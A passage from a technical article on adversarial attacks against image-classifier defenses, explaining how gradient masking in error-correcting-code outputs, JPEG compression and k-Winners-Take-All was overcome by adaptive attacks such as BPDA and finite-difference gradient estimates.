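| Four networks, 64-bit codewords, tanh | 89.6% | 60.1% |
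| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 87.1% | 47.0% |

The single network in the second row used the same kind of decoder but kept only 9.9% accuracy under PGD, so the decoder didn't stop the attack by itself. Accuracy under attack rose sharply only when separate networks produced the bits.

### The output chain on paper

Tramèr and colleagues read the released code and found that it applies a sigmoid to each network's output, takes the logarithm of the merged result, and uses a softmax to turn this into probabilities. The attack's cross-entropy loss then takes another logarithm. They called this sequence "exceptionally numerically unstable" and suspected that it was causing the gradient problems.

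They describe the squashing function as a sigmoid and the codewords as zeros and ones. Philippon and Gagné (2023) name tanh instead in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*. Verma and Swami use "sigmoid" for any S-shaped function, and the network behind the 57% figure used tanh with codewords of +1 and −1.

The choice between tanh and the logistic sigmoid affects when the gradient disappears. In 32-bit arithmetic, tanh rounds to exactly 1 or −1 once its input is more than about 9 from zero, and its slope, 1 − tanh², is then zero. The logistic sigmoid rounds to 1 only for inputs above 16.6, and its slope stays above zero for negative inputs down to at least −87.

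In exact arithmetic, the logarithm and softmax only perform the division in the decoding formula. If r is the list of scores after taking the maximum with zero, the softmax exponentiates log r to recover r, then divides by the total. The logarithm in the loss then undoes the softmax's exponential. As with a repeated log-softmax, the extra layer is equivalent to log(exp(y)), which equals y when y is a list of log-probabilities. In 32-bit arithmetic, this equality fails when exp(y) rounds to 1 or 0.

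Boytsov and colleagues attribute one of the cases in Tramèr and colleagues' paper to an additional "log-softmaxing". They don't name the defense, but this one fits because its code takes a logarithm and then a softmax. The library function log-softmax applies them in the opposite order. The defense's softmax followed by the loss's logarithm also forms a log-softmax, which is harmless when its inputs are accurate. Here, tanh may already have rounded the input scores, and the maximum may have set them to zero.

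### One input through the chain

This example uses four classes with the codewords (+1, +1, +1, +1), (+1, −1, +1, −1), (+1, +1, −1, −1) and (+1, −1, −1, +1), and an image of the first class. The table shows each step of the chain for two sets of network outputs. The middle column gives the exact values for the larger outputs, and the last column gives the values computed in 32-bit arithmetic.

| Step | Moderate outputs | Large outputs, exact | Large outputs, 32-bit |
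|---|---|---|---|
| Network outputs | 3, 2, 2.5, 1 | 12, 10, 11, 9.5 | 12, 10, 11, 9.5 |
| After tanh | 0.995, 0.964, 0.987, 0.762 | all between 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ and 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Class scores | 3.71, 0.26, 0.21, −0.19 | 4.00, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, 7.6 × 10⁻⁹, −6.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| After maximum with zero | 3.71, 0.26, 0.21, 0 | 4.00, 1.5 × 10⁻⁸, 7.6 × 10⁻⁹, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| After logarithm | 1.31, −1.36, −1.56, −∞ | 1.39, −18.0, −18.7, −∞ | 1.39, −∞, −∞, −∞ |
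| After softmax | 0.888, 0.061, 0.051, 0 | 1 − 5.6 × 10⁻⁹, 3.7 × 10⁻⁹, 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Loss | 0.119 | 5.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 |
| Gradient for the fourth output | −0.21 | −1.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 or invalid |

With moderate outputs, the gradient is largest for the fourth output, the least certain bit, and its sign there means the attack should lower that output. With large outputs, the exact gradient points the same way. It is about 10⁻⁸, which a 32-bit float can easily hold, and PGD would take a full step on it.

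The computed gradient is lost at the first operation, where tanh rounds all four values to 1. Later operations can't distinguish these outputs from any others above 9, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient reaching tanh by a slope of zero. The result can also be an invalid number, because the logarithm has an infinite slope at zero. Adding a tiny constant before the logarithm prevents the invalid number but doesn't restore the gradient.

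### Tanh, the maximum and the logarithm

Of the three operations, tanh loses the gradient earliest as the outputs grow. An ordinary softmax with a logit margin of 10 still has a gradient of about 5 × 10⁻⁵, but a tanh unit with an output of 10 has a gradient of zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

Taking the maximum with zero can remove the gradient even in exact arithmetic. Suppose the outputs are 0.55, 1.47, 1.47 and 1.47, which tanh turns into 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9. The scores are then 3.2, −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4. The maximum sets the three negative scores to zero, so the first class gets a probability of exactly 1, and small changes to the outputs don't alter this. The gradient is therefore zero, although none of the outputs is near saturation. With ten classes, this should be much rarer, because all nine other classes would need scores of zero or less. But any class with a negative score still drops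 out of the gradient, which then contains no information about how to reach that class. The version with zeros and ones avoids this, since its scores are always positive and, as Verma and Swami note, it doesn't need the maximum.

The logarithm does little to mask the gradient when a score is positive. Its slope is one divided by the score, which is about 6.8 × 10⁷ for the second class in the middle column. Backpropagation multiplies this slope by the class's probability, 3.7 × 10⁻⁹, and gets the correct derivative, 0.25. The logarithm fails only when a score is exactly zero, and by then tanh or the maximum has usually blocked the gradient. On this analysis, the logarithm is the least damaging of the three operations, even though the case is named after it.

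No published experiment separates the effects of the squashing function and the logarithm on the original networks. Tramèr and colleagues removed both together and changed the loss at the same time. The 9.9% for a single network shows that the chain doesn't always mask the gradient. The amount of masking depends on how large the outputs are, and training separate networks may have made them larger.

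### Two readings of the accuracy curve

Verma and Swami considered gradient masking. They plotted accuracy under PGD against the perturbation limit ε for a random sample of 200 test images. On the MNIST handwritten digits, accuracy dropped sharply around ε = 0.5 and then approached zero. They called this "crucial evidence" that the robustness was genuine, presumably because they expected a masked classifier to keep its accuracy at any limit. They also argued that obfuscated gradients were unlikely to be the main cause of the robustness, since the defense used only standard components apart from the output encoding.

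Tramèr and colleagues instead considered the same curve a clear sign of masking, because accuracy was still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5.

Their reading is correct. At a limit of 0.5, an attacker can turn any digit into the same grey square by setting every pixel to 0.5. The classifier has to give all these squares one label, which is right for only about a tenth of the digits, so true robust accuracy at this limit is at most about 10%. Sampling error on 200 images is about 7 percentage points, far too little to explain a result near 40%. PGD had missed adversarial examples that an attacker could construct without any gradient. Verma and Swami had themselves mentioned the grey image as the reason for the drop.

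The later fall to zero is weak evidence against masking, because a masked classifier's curve can also reach zero. When the perturbation limit is large, even poor attack directions can lead to a mistake.

Another MNIST result should have raised doubts. Two of the four-network classifiers kept 100% accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes a mistake. Philippon and Gagné point out that this attack has no built-in limit on the size of the change. It should eventually succeed on every image unless the evaluators impose a limit.

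The MNIST curve extends to ε = 0.5, but the CIFAR-10 curve stops near 0.3. The grey-image argument therefore proves masking only on MNIST, whereas the attack that broke the defense was on CIFAR-10.

### How the attack broke the defense

Tramèr and colleagues note that the original evaluation contained no adaptive attack. They built one in two stages. They kept the perturbation limit at 0.031, the limit at which Verma and Swami had reported 57% robust accuracy.

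First they removed the sigmoid after each network and the logarithm in the merging step, and replaced cross-entropy with the logit-margin loss. This brought accuracy below 20%. The example above shows why the loss had to change too. Without tanh, the large outputs give class scores of 42.5, 3.5, 1.5 and 0.5, a margin of 39. At that margin, the true-class term of the cross-entropy gradient is already zero. With 32-bit codewords and outputs around 10, the margin would be about 320, and the entire gradient would be zero. At any margin, the logit-margin loss has a gradient of −2 for the second and fourth outputs, the two bits that distinguish the first class from the second.

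In the second stage, they searched harder with the same loss. They aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes in turn, from five random starting points per class, which took 45 runs of 100 steps, or 4,500 steps per image. They also counted an image as broken if any step in a run fooled the classifier, even if the last one didn't. Together, these changes brought accuracy below 5%.

Repairing the gradient therefore still left up to a fifth of the images correctly classified under attack, and the rest of the drop in accuracy came from changing the attack's search. The code itself may be one reason, because every wrong codeword is equally far from the correct one. An attack that always follows the closest rival can keep switching between rivals and make little progress towards any of them, which fixing the target class prevents.

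Zhang, Tondi and Barni (2020) independently reached the same conclusion in *On the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error correcting output codes*. Using the Carlini–Wagner attack and a new variant of it, they found that a properly executed white-box attack fools these networks with rather small changes. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) adds that neither the original paper nor Tramèr and colleagues had tried a black-box attack, which would have avoided the numerical problem because it doesn't need the network's gradient.

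### Networks that share no layers

Philippon and Gagné asked whether the codes could still help once the numerical fault was gone. They trained the networks with a hinge loss, which is zero once an output is beyond +1 or −1 on the correct side. Their decoder keeps tanh but drops the maximum and the logarithm, feeding the class scores directly into a softmax.

Philippon and Gagné also varied how much the bits share, comparing groups of four bits on shared layers with a fully independent network for every bit. Verma and Swami's networks each produce several bits, so the bits from one network depend on the same internal features. Philippon and Gagné report that a later defense, *Error-Correcting Output Codes with Ensemble Diversity for Robust Learning in Neural Networks* (2019), also shares layers, although it adds a training term that rewards diversity.

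The table gives accuracy on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation limit of 0.031. Each attack runs PGD for 200 steps and counts as successful on an image if any step produces a successful adversarial example.

| Codewords and networks | Cross-entropy, with tanh | Cross-entropy, tanh removed | Logit margin, with tanh | Logit margin, tanh removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, shared | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
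| 16-bit, independent | 26.4% | 27.7% | 26.6% | 27.5% |
| 32-bit, shared | 18.0% | 40.0% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| 32-bit, independent | 31.4% | 38.3% | 25.0% | 25.8% |
| 64-bit, shared | 31.3% | 45.4% | 5.6% | 6.1% |
| 64-bit, independent | 34.0% | 38.6% | 23.6% | 25.3% |

The independent networks with 16-bit codewords kept 26.4% accuracy under the strongest of these attacks, and 27.0% under the strongest attack that limited the overall length of the change. Ordinary networks fell to about 0%, whether alone or in groups of up to 16. The 16-bit shared version, which has the same layout as Verma and Swami's 16-bit defense, kept only 1.4%.

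These results suggest that independence provides some real protection. Any two of the 16-bit codewords differ in at least 8 bits, so an attacker has to flip at least 4. Shared layers let one change to the image flip many bits together. Successful attacks on the shared networks typically flipped 8 or more bits, while on the independent ones they often flipped close to the minimum of 4.

The 26% is still only an upper bound, possibly a loose one. The attacks were untargeted, without the search over nine target classes that had helped to break the original defense. On the 16-bit independent networks, counting a success at any step instead of only at the last one lowered accuracy from 41.1% to 26.4%. PGD had therefore found adversarial examples for about 15% of the images and then moved away from them, so its loss or step size was poorly suited to the attack. Philippon and Gagné argue that masking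 has little or no effect because accuracy falls to about 0% at a limit of 0.08. That is much better evidence than accuracy that is still 40% at 0.5, but it doesn't show how many adversarial examples the attack missed at 0.031.

### Why removing tanh can weaken an attack

Removing tanh weakened the cross-entropy attack in every row of the table. For the 32-bit shared networks, accuracy under attack rose from 18.0% to 40.0%. This looks odd if tanh was what destroyed the gradient in the original defense.

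In these networks, however, tanh destroyed little of the gradient. The hinge loss falls to zero once an output reaches 1, where tanh still has a slope of 0.42. Tanh also limits the class scores by capping each bit's value at 1. Each bit in which two codewords differ adds twice its value to the margin between the two classes, so 16 differing bits can add at most 32. Without tanh, outputs that average 3.3 on those bits give a margin of about 106, which saturates the cross-entropy loss and leaves it with no gradient at all in 32-bit arithmetic.

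Removing tanh changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points in every row under the logit-margin loss, which doesn't saturate. Philippon and Gagné's ordinary ensembles, which use no codewords, show the same effect. When they summed the softmax probabilities of 16 networks, the cross-entropy attack left 0.4% accuracy. When they summed the logits instead, that attack left 61.3%, but an attack using the logit-margin loss left 0.0%.

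Saturation may also explain why cross-entropy did worse on longer codewords even with tanh in place. The closest codewords differ by 8, 16 or 32 bits, depending on their length, so tanh caps the logit margin between them at 16, 32 or 64. Cross-entropy starts to lose the true-class term of its gradient at a margin of about 16.6, just above the cap for the shortest codewords. It did as well as the logit-margin loss on those and much worse on the two longer lengths. This pattern is consistent with saturation, but only a rerun in higher precision could confirm it.

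A second problem is that removing tanh, unlike dividing the logits by a constant, can change the predicted class. Suppose two classes differ in four bits, and the outputs, counted as positive when they favour the correct class, are −5, 1, 1 and 1. Their sum is −2, so the simplified network chooses the wrong class. After tanh, the sum is about 1.3, so the original network chooses the correct one. An attack on the simplified network can therefore keep pushing one bit long after this has stopped affecting the original network's prediction. An evaluator has to check every adversarial example on the original network, and should try the attack both with and without tanh. Removing tanh helped the Carlini–Wagner attack on all nine codeword networks that Philippon and Gagné trained on CIFAR-10.

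### Newer decoders

Philippon and Gagné's decoder avoids two of the three faults, but it can still saturate if training produces large outputs or if the codewords are long. A more recent design removes the squashing function as well. Chou and Chen (2025), in *Contrastive ECOC*, learn the codewords from data and compute class probabilities from cosine similarities, which measure how closely the direction of the network's output vector matches that of each codeword:

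pₖ = exp(sim(c, Cₖ)) / Σᵢ exp(sim(c, Cᵢ))

Here c is the network's output vector. A cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so the logit margin can't exceed 2. With ten classes, the largest possible probability is about 0.45, far below the level at which the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero.

Under PGD on CIFAR-10, their three variants kept 2.4%, 3.2% and 14.5% accuracy, compared with 0% for a standard network. They tested only PGD and a one-step attack, so 14.5% is a loose upper bound on robust accuracy, even though this output layer lacks the fault in Verma and Swami's.

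## Why JPEG compression and similar layers give no useful gradient

JPEG compression blocks the gradient at the input, unlike the error-correcting-code defense, which lost its gradient at the output through unintended rounding errors. The JPEG format rounds coarsely to save space. When a defender compresses and decodes each image before classifying it, every derivative has to pass back through that rounding to reach the original pixels.

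### The steps of JPEG compression

JPEG is named after the Joint Photographic Experts Group, formed in 1986 to write a standard for compressing photographs. CCITT published the standard in 1992 as *Digital Compression and Coding of Continuous-tone Still images*. A JPEG encoder discards detail that people hardly notice, and a decoder rebuilds an approximate image from the rest.

| Step | What the software does | Slope |
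|---|---|---|
| Colour conversion | Turns red, green and blue into one brightness channel and two colour (chroma) channels | Constant |
| Chroma subsampling | Averages the colour channels over small groups of pixels, often 2 by 2 | Constant |
| Cosine transform | Turns each 8 by 8 block of a channel into 64 frequency coefficients | Constant |
| Division | Divides each coefficient by its step size from a quantization table | Constant |
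| Rounding | Replaces each result with the nearest whole number | Zero, with jumps |
| Lossless coding | Packs the whole numbers into a file, from which the decoder recovers them exactly | No net effect |
| Decoding | Multiplies by the step sizes, reverses the transform and restores the colours | Constant |
| Output | Rounds pixels to whole numbers and clips them to 0–255 | Zero, with jumps |

Most of the pipeline is linear and therefore easy to differentiate. Brightness, for example, is 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. Subsampling discards information but still has a well-defined derivative. When it averages four pixels, the derivative with respect to each pixel is one quarter.

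The cosine transform is linear as well. After subtracting 128 from each pixel value f(x, y), the encoder computes:

F(u, v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) cos((2x + 1)uπ/16) cos((2y + 1)vπ/16)

Here u and v run from 0 to 7 and specify how fast the pattern varies in each direction. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for the other frequencies. For the lowest frequency, where u and v are both 0, every cosine is 1, so the coefficient is the sum of the 64 values divided by 8.

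The quantization table has larger steps for higher frequencies. A common table for brightness uses a step of 16 for the lowest frequency and 99 for the highest. A quality setting scales the whole table. In the most widely used software, quality 50 leaves this table unchanged, quality 75 halves the steps, and quality 20 multiplies them by 2.5.

### The slope of one coefficient

If a coefficient is 37.4 and the quantization step is 16, the encoder divides to get 2.34 and rounds to 2, and the decoder multiplies by 16 to get 32. Any coefficient between 24 and 40 gives the same result, so a small change to 37.4 has no effect and the slope is zero. When the coefficient passes 40, the decoded value jumps to 48, and the slope is undefined at the jump.

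This zero blocks the input gradient for almost every image, whatever the network has learned, so PGD never moves a pixel.

The slope describes only very small changes. If the coefficient rises by a full step of 16, from 37.4 to 53.4, the decoded value also rises by 16, from 32 to 48. Over that distance, rounding has an average slope of 1, the same as leaving the coefficient unrounded.

### Perturbations that survive compression

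Suppose the attacker brightens all 64 pixels of a block by 8 grey levels, which a perturbation limit of 8/255 allows. The lowest-frequency coefficient rises by 64 × 8 / 8 = 64, or exactly four steps of 16. A coefficient of 37.4 becomes 101.4, which decodes to 96 instead of 32. The other coefficients don't change, so compression removes none of the perturbation and the decoded block is also 8 grey levels brighter (unless clipping interferes).

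If the attacker instead adds a fine checkerboard to a plain grey block, alternately raising and lowering pixels by 7 grey levels, the highest-frequency coefficient becomes about 46. This is less than half of its step of 99, so it rounds to zero. All the other coefficients also round to zero, and the decoded block is plain grey again.

JPEG thus removes some perturbations and leaves others intact. Some survive even stronger compression. At quality 20, the quantization step for the lowest frequency is 40, and the same 64-point shift still moves the decoded coefficient by 40 or 80, which is 5 or 10 grey levels. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 784 blocks, and the attacker can choose a different shift for each.

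Rounding can also enlarge a change. Brightening a block by one grey level adds 8 to its lowest-frequency coefficient. If the step is 16 and the coefficient rises from 37.4 to 45.4, its decoded value rises from 32 to 48, which makes the decoded block two grey levels brighter.

### JPEG as a defense

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, noted that nearly all image datasets consist of JPEG files. They reasoned that an adversarial perturbation would probably push an image out of the set that JPEG can produce, and that compressing it again might bring it back. They attacked OverFeat, an ImageNet classifier, with a single gradient step and then compressed the images at quality 75. In one example, the network labeled a lizard "agama" with 99% probability, but after a change of one grey level it labeled the image "rock crab" with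 93%. Compression restored the "agama" label with 96%. Larger perturbations mostly survived compression, and Dziugaite et al. concluded that JPEG was "far from a solution".

In *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) added retraining, which they called vaccination. They trained nine versions of a classifier on images compressed at qualities from 100 down to 20. They then ran each version on the input at all nine qualities and took a vote over the 81 predictions. For their main results, they computed the attacks on the original network, without compression. They suggested that the defender could switch to another combination of qualities if an attacker learned of the scheme.

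*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) compared JPEG at quality 75 with four other transformations on ImageNet, including bit-depth reduction, which allows each pixel fewer distinct values. The attacker knew the network's weights but did not know the images would be transformed. All the transformations helped, and retraining the network on transformed images helped much more, as long as the attacks were still computed on the original network. When Guo and colleagues computed new attacks on the retrained networks, JPEG and bit-depth reduction were weak defenses.

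*SHIELD* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) made the compression random. It picks a quality of 20, 40, 60 or 80 separately for each 8 by 8 block, and four retrained networks vote on the label. After testing on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the researchers claimed that compression eliminates up to 98% of attacks by someone who knows the network but not the defense.

The table gives accuracy figures from three of these studies. Guo and colleagues reported their JPEG results only as curves.

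| Study and attack | Unaltered images, no defense | Attacked, no defense | Attacked, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and colleagues, ImageNet, one step of 1/255 | 58% | 23% | 48% |
| The same, one step of 5/255 | 58% | 11% | 26% |
| The same, one step of 10/255 | 58% | 9% | 17% |
| Das and colleagues (81 votes), CIFAR-10, one step of 0.02 | 82.9% | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| The same, traffic signs, one step of 0.08 | 97.8% | 41.0% | 73.4% |
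| Das and colleagues (SHIELD), ImageNet, one step, ε = 4 | 75.6% | 18.4% | 59.3% |
| The same, repeated steps, ε = 4 | 75.6% | 7.5% | 65.6% |
| The same, Carlini–Wagner attack | 75.6% | 10.3% | 71.9% |

Every row reports a transfer attack, in which the attacker targeted a network without the defense. The SHIELD rows show how such attacks can mislead. Repeated steps did more damage than one step to the undefended network but less damage than one step to the defended network, as expected if repeated steps fit the perturbation closely to a network other than the one being tested.

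### Removing perturbations and blocking gradients

Supporters of JPEG defenses made two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that compression removes the adversarial perturbation. If it does so for every perturbation within the allowed limit, the classifier really is more robust. The second is that rounding stops the attacker from computing a useful gradient, which makes adversarial examples harder to find but does not remove them.

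Das and colleagues argue that the rounding step in SHIELD suppresses the high-frequency detail that attacks tend to add, and also makes the defense hard to optimise against. Guo and colleagues put more weight on making optimisation hard. They expected a median filter to be a weak defense because an attacker can backpropagate through it, and recommended transformations that are both non-differentiable and random.

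There is decent evidence that JPEG removes perturbations that were made without taking it into account. Dziugaite and colleagues tested whether any change of the same size would have the same effect. They took the pixel changes that compression makes to an attacked image, shuffled them into random positions and added them to the image. This lowered accuracy from 23% to 7%, while real compression raised it from 23% to 48%. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) attributes the gain mainly to the loss of high frequencies, and reports that JPEG2000 did better than JPEG, especially at high compression.

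The loss of high frequencies can't be the whole explanation. In the SHIELD experiments, plain JPEG at quality 100, which discards very little frequency detail, brought accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack back to 74.4%, close to the 75.0% it gave on unaltered images. Das and colleagues had seen the same thing with DeepFool, another attack that seeks the smallest successful change, and suggested that chroma subsampling was responsible, since it happens at any quality. Another explanation is that both attacks leave the image just past the classifier's boundary, where even slight smoothing may push it back. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, restored accuracy to 70.4%.

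The accuracies in the table don't test the second claim, because none of the attacks tried to differentiate through the compression. The most informative experiment is Guo and colleagues' attack on the retrained networks. Their attacker ignored JPEG and used the network's own gradient, and many of the perturbations still survived compression. Much of the earlier protection had therefore come from attacking the wrong network. Das and colleagues knew of two proposed ways to get a gradient through JPEG, including BPDA, but didn't run either against SHIELD. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against Guo and colleagues' JPEG and bit-depth defenses and circumvented both.

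### Zero, undefined and misleading gradients

A non-differentiable layer can shatter the gradient in several ways, and an attack program behaves differently in each case.

Rounding gives a gradient of zero. Bit-depth reduction rounds as JPEG does, but directly on the pixels. Guo and colleagues reduced images to 3 bits, or eight levels per colour channel. If the levels are evenly spaced, they are about 36 grey levels apart. A pixel of value 100 becomes 109, and so does every value from 92 to 108, so an attacker who can change a pixel by at most 8 grey levels can't change the output for this one. A pixel of 95 also becomes 109, but if the attacker lowers it to 91, the output is 73. The attacker can push about 44% of the 256 possible pixel values across a threshold, and each crossing moves the output by more than four times the allowed change.

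Thermometer encoding, another example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, using more ones for higher values. Athalye and colleagues show how 0.66 becomes 1111110000 on a scale from 0 to 1 with ten levels. Small changes to the pixel leave the row the same, so the gradient is again zero.

Even extremely fine rounding at the output can make backpropagation fail completely. Tramèr and colleagues describe an undefended network whose final layer rounds the logits this way, which hardly changes the predictions. An attacker could still estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring the difference in the output, as long as the input change is large enough to move the logits across several rounding levels.

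With an external codec, the gradient is undefined. Automatic differentiation software records each operation in a computation graph so that it can work backward through them. Dziugaite and colleagues compressed their images with an image library's save function, which takes in and returns plain pixel values without recording the operations in between. An attack program that tries to work backward through this function may stop with an error. It may also treat the decoded image as a constant and report a gradient of zero, which is worse for an evaluator because the attack then runs to the end and the model's measured accuracy is high.

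In the third case, the gradient exists, is nonzero and is correct at the current image, but no longer applies a tiny distance away. This can happen in networks made only of smooth operations, and a layer with jumps can also be designed to cause it.

### k-Winners-Take-All

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to build such a network. Most image classifiers pass the values in each layer through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a function that compares all the values in the layer:

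φₖ(y)ⱼ = yⱼ if yⱼ is among the k largest values in y, and 0 otherwise

They set k to a fixed share γ of the layer's size, usually 10% or 20%.

Suppose a layer has the values 3, 2.01, 2.00, 0.5 and −1, k is 2, and the next layer multiplies them by 1, 5, −5, 0 and 0 and adds the results. The winners are 3 and 2.01, so the sum is 3 + 10.05 = 13.05. If the second value falls to 2.00 and the third rises to 2.01, the third replaces the second as a winner, and the sum drops to 3 − 10.05 = −7.05. With a ReLU, the same change would only move the sum from 3.05 to 2.95.

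The gradient before the switch doesn't show that a switch is near. It is 5 for the second value and 0 for the third, which is correct as long as the winners stay the same. While they do, the whole network is a linear function of its input. Both k-Winners-Take-All and ReLU networks are made of linear pieces, but only the ReLU network's pieces join at the edges.

Xiao and colleagues proved that the jumps are dense in wide layers. Their theorem covers a layer with random weights, and it measures only the part of a change at right angles to the input, because rescaling the whole input doesn't change which values are largest. If β is the squared size of that part relative to the input, and m is the number of inputs, any change of at least this size almost certainly alters the set of winners once the width is of the order of

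(m / γβ) · log(m / γβ)

Apart from the logarithm, a layer ten times as wide guarantees a switch for a β ten times smaller.

They explain that training still works because, in a wide layer, different images have mostly different winners, and one weight update changes only a few of those winners. The training loss also sums over many images, so a jump in the loss on one image barely changes the total. An attack works on a single image, so these jumps are not averaged out.

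On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation limit of 0.031, a network with γ = 0.1 kept 13.1% accuracy under the strongest attack Xiao and colleagues tried, compared with 0% for the same network with ReLUs. With adversarial training, the accuracies were 50.7% and 43.6%. Xiao and colleagues knew how Athalye and colleagues had broken earlier defenses, but thought BPDA would fail here because they knew of no smooth approximation of the function and expected the errors of any approximation to build up from layer to layer.

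### Averaging over the jumps

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the original 40. The loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then moved the input in a random direction, changing it by no more than 0.1%, and plotted the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest logit. The curve had plateaus separated by sudden jumps. The gradient gives the slope of the current plateau, but most of the change in the loss happens at the jumps.

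They therefore decided to estimate the trend over a much wider region from finite differences, which need no stand-in for the activation function. A standard estimate of this kind is:

g(x) ≈ 1/(2σ²N) · Σⱼ δⱼ ( L(x + δⱼ) − L(x − δⱼ) )

Each δⱼ is a random perturbation of the whole image with standard deviation σ, and N is the number of pairs. If adding δⱼ gives a higher loss than subtracting it, the estimate moves towards δⱼ, and otherwise away from it. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random perturbations at each step, with a standard deviation equal to the limit of 8/255.

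The formula printed in their paper instead averages the backpropagated gradients at the perturbed images, although the surrounding text describes finite differences. The two are not equivalent for a function with jumps. JPEG's rounding staircase has zero slope at almost every point, so an average of slopes is zero however many points it includes. Finite differences include the jumps, so over several steps of the staircase they give an average slope close to 1.

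After 100 steps of the attack, accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the network with ordinary training. For the adversarially trained network, it fell to 0.16% from 50.0%, which is the figure Tramèr and colleagues quote for the original claim. The attack used about two million perturbed copies of each image, which is practical for an evaluation but far more than PGD normally needs.

The second result is more surprising because adversarial training alone gives some real protection, and adding k-Winners-Take-All destroyed nearly all of it. Tramèr and colleagues explain that adversarial training works only if the attack used in training reliably finds adversarial examples. The plateaus caused that attack to miss some too, so the network never learned to resist them. Athalye and colleagues had found a weaker version of this effect with thermometer encoding. An adversarially trained network that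 used the encoding kept 30% accuracy under their attack, compared with about 50% for adversarial training alone.

### Switching in ordinary networks

Ordinary networks have a milder form of the same problem. A ReLU passes no gradient while its input is negative, and max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, passes a gradient only to that value. An attack step can turn ReLU units on or off, or change which value in a window is largest. Lee and Chandrakasan found that during a one-step attack of 8/255 on a small CIFAR-10 network, these changes occurred in about 8% of the ReLU units and about 21% of the max-pooling units.

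They then used smooth approximations of both operations when computing the gradient. On a larger network for photographs of house numbers, this lowered accuracy under a one-step attack of 4/255 from 49.7% to 39.7%, but under PGD only from 4.1% to 3.8%. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one, so fewer units switch before the next correction. Smaller steps don't help against k-Winners-Take-All, because even a very small step can change the winners.

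## Recovering a usable gradient through JPEG and other layers

JPEG compression takes much less computation to attack than k-Winners-Take-All because its output roughly follows its input over large enough changes, and an attacker can use that directly. Athalye and colleagues generalized this approach as backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

### The BPDA algorithm

BPDA changes one operation in backpropagation. The attacker picks a smooth function s whose output is close to that of the real layer g, then repeats four steps:

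1. Run the current image through the classifier with the real layer g in place, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the output of g as usual.
3. Multiply by the derivative of s at the layer's input, instead of the derivative of g.
4. Continue back to the pixels and take a PGD step.

The gradient is only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than usual. A poor stand-in for the layer can make the attack fail, but it can't produce a false success because the attacker checks the final image on the real classifier.

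For JPEG, the simplest stand-in is the identity function, s(x) = x, whose derivative is 1. If f is the network behind the compression step, the gradient becomes:

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), evaluated at z = g(x)

The attacker compresses the image, computes the network's gradient at the compressed version, and uses that gradient to change the original image. Athalye and colleagues justify this for layers whose output is close to their input. Most preprocessing defenses meet this condition because they have to preserve the picture.

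If g(x) never differs from x by more than η, its average slope over a distance d is within 2η/d of 1. This doesn't determine the slope at a point, since a very fine staircase stays close to its input and is still flat almost everywhere. Rounding a coefficient with a step of 16 gives η = 8. Brightening a block by 8 grey levels moves its lowest-frequency coefficient by 64, so the average slope is between 0.75 and 1.25. The highest-frequency coefficient has a step of 99, and a checkerboard of 8 grey levels moves it by only about 53, so the average slope could be anything from 0 to almost 3. The identity is therefore a good stand-in for coarse patterns but a poor one for fine patterns, which compression may erase.

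The coefficient of 37.4 from the earlier example decodes to 32. Suppose the loss rises with the decoded value and the network makes a mistake once this value exceeds 39. With the real derivative, PGD never moves. With the identity in its place, the network's gradient at 32 passes unchanged to the coefficient. If each step brightens the block by a quarter of a grey level, the coefficient rises by 2. After one step it is 39.4, which still decodes to 32. After the second it is 41.4, which decodes to 48, and the network makes a mistake.

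### Why the real layer stays in the forward pass

An attacker could use the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, but this usually works worse. In the example, using the identity in the forward pass removes the compression. The simplified classifier makes a mistake at 39.4, so an attack that stops at its first success would stop there, while the real classifier still decodes 32 and classifies the image correctly. The network's gradient would also be computed on an uncompressed image, which the defended network never receives. Supporters of JPEG defenses had used this same transfer attack in their evaluations.

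Athalye and colleagues found that replacing the layer in both the forward and backward passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding than replacing it only in the backward pass, as BPDA does. Replacing it in both passes was completely ineffective against PixelDefend, a defense that uses a generative model to move each image to a more probable one nearby. BPDA cut PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, compared with the 46% its designers had claimed.

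BPDA did less well against Defense-GAN, which replaces each handwritten digit with the closest image that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator itself can produce adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defense would leave unchanged. The real defense searches imperfectly, so it changed these examples. BPDA reduced the real defense's accuracy only to 55%.

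### Differentiable JPEG

A stand-in that imitates the layer closely enough can work in both directions. Shin and Song (2017), in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, rebuilt the JPEG pipeline from differentiable operations. For rounding, they used a cubic approximation, where ⌊x⌉ is the nearest whole number to x:

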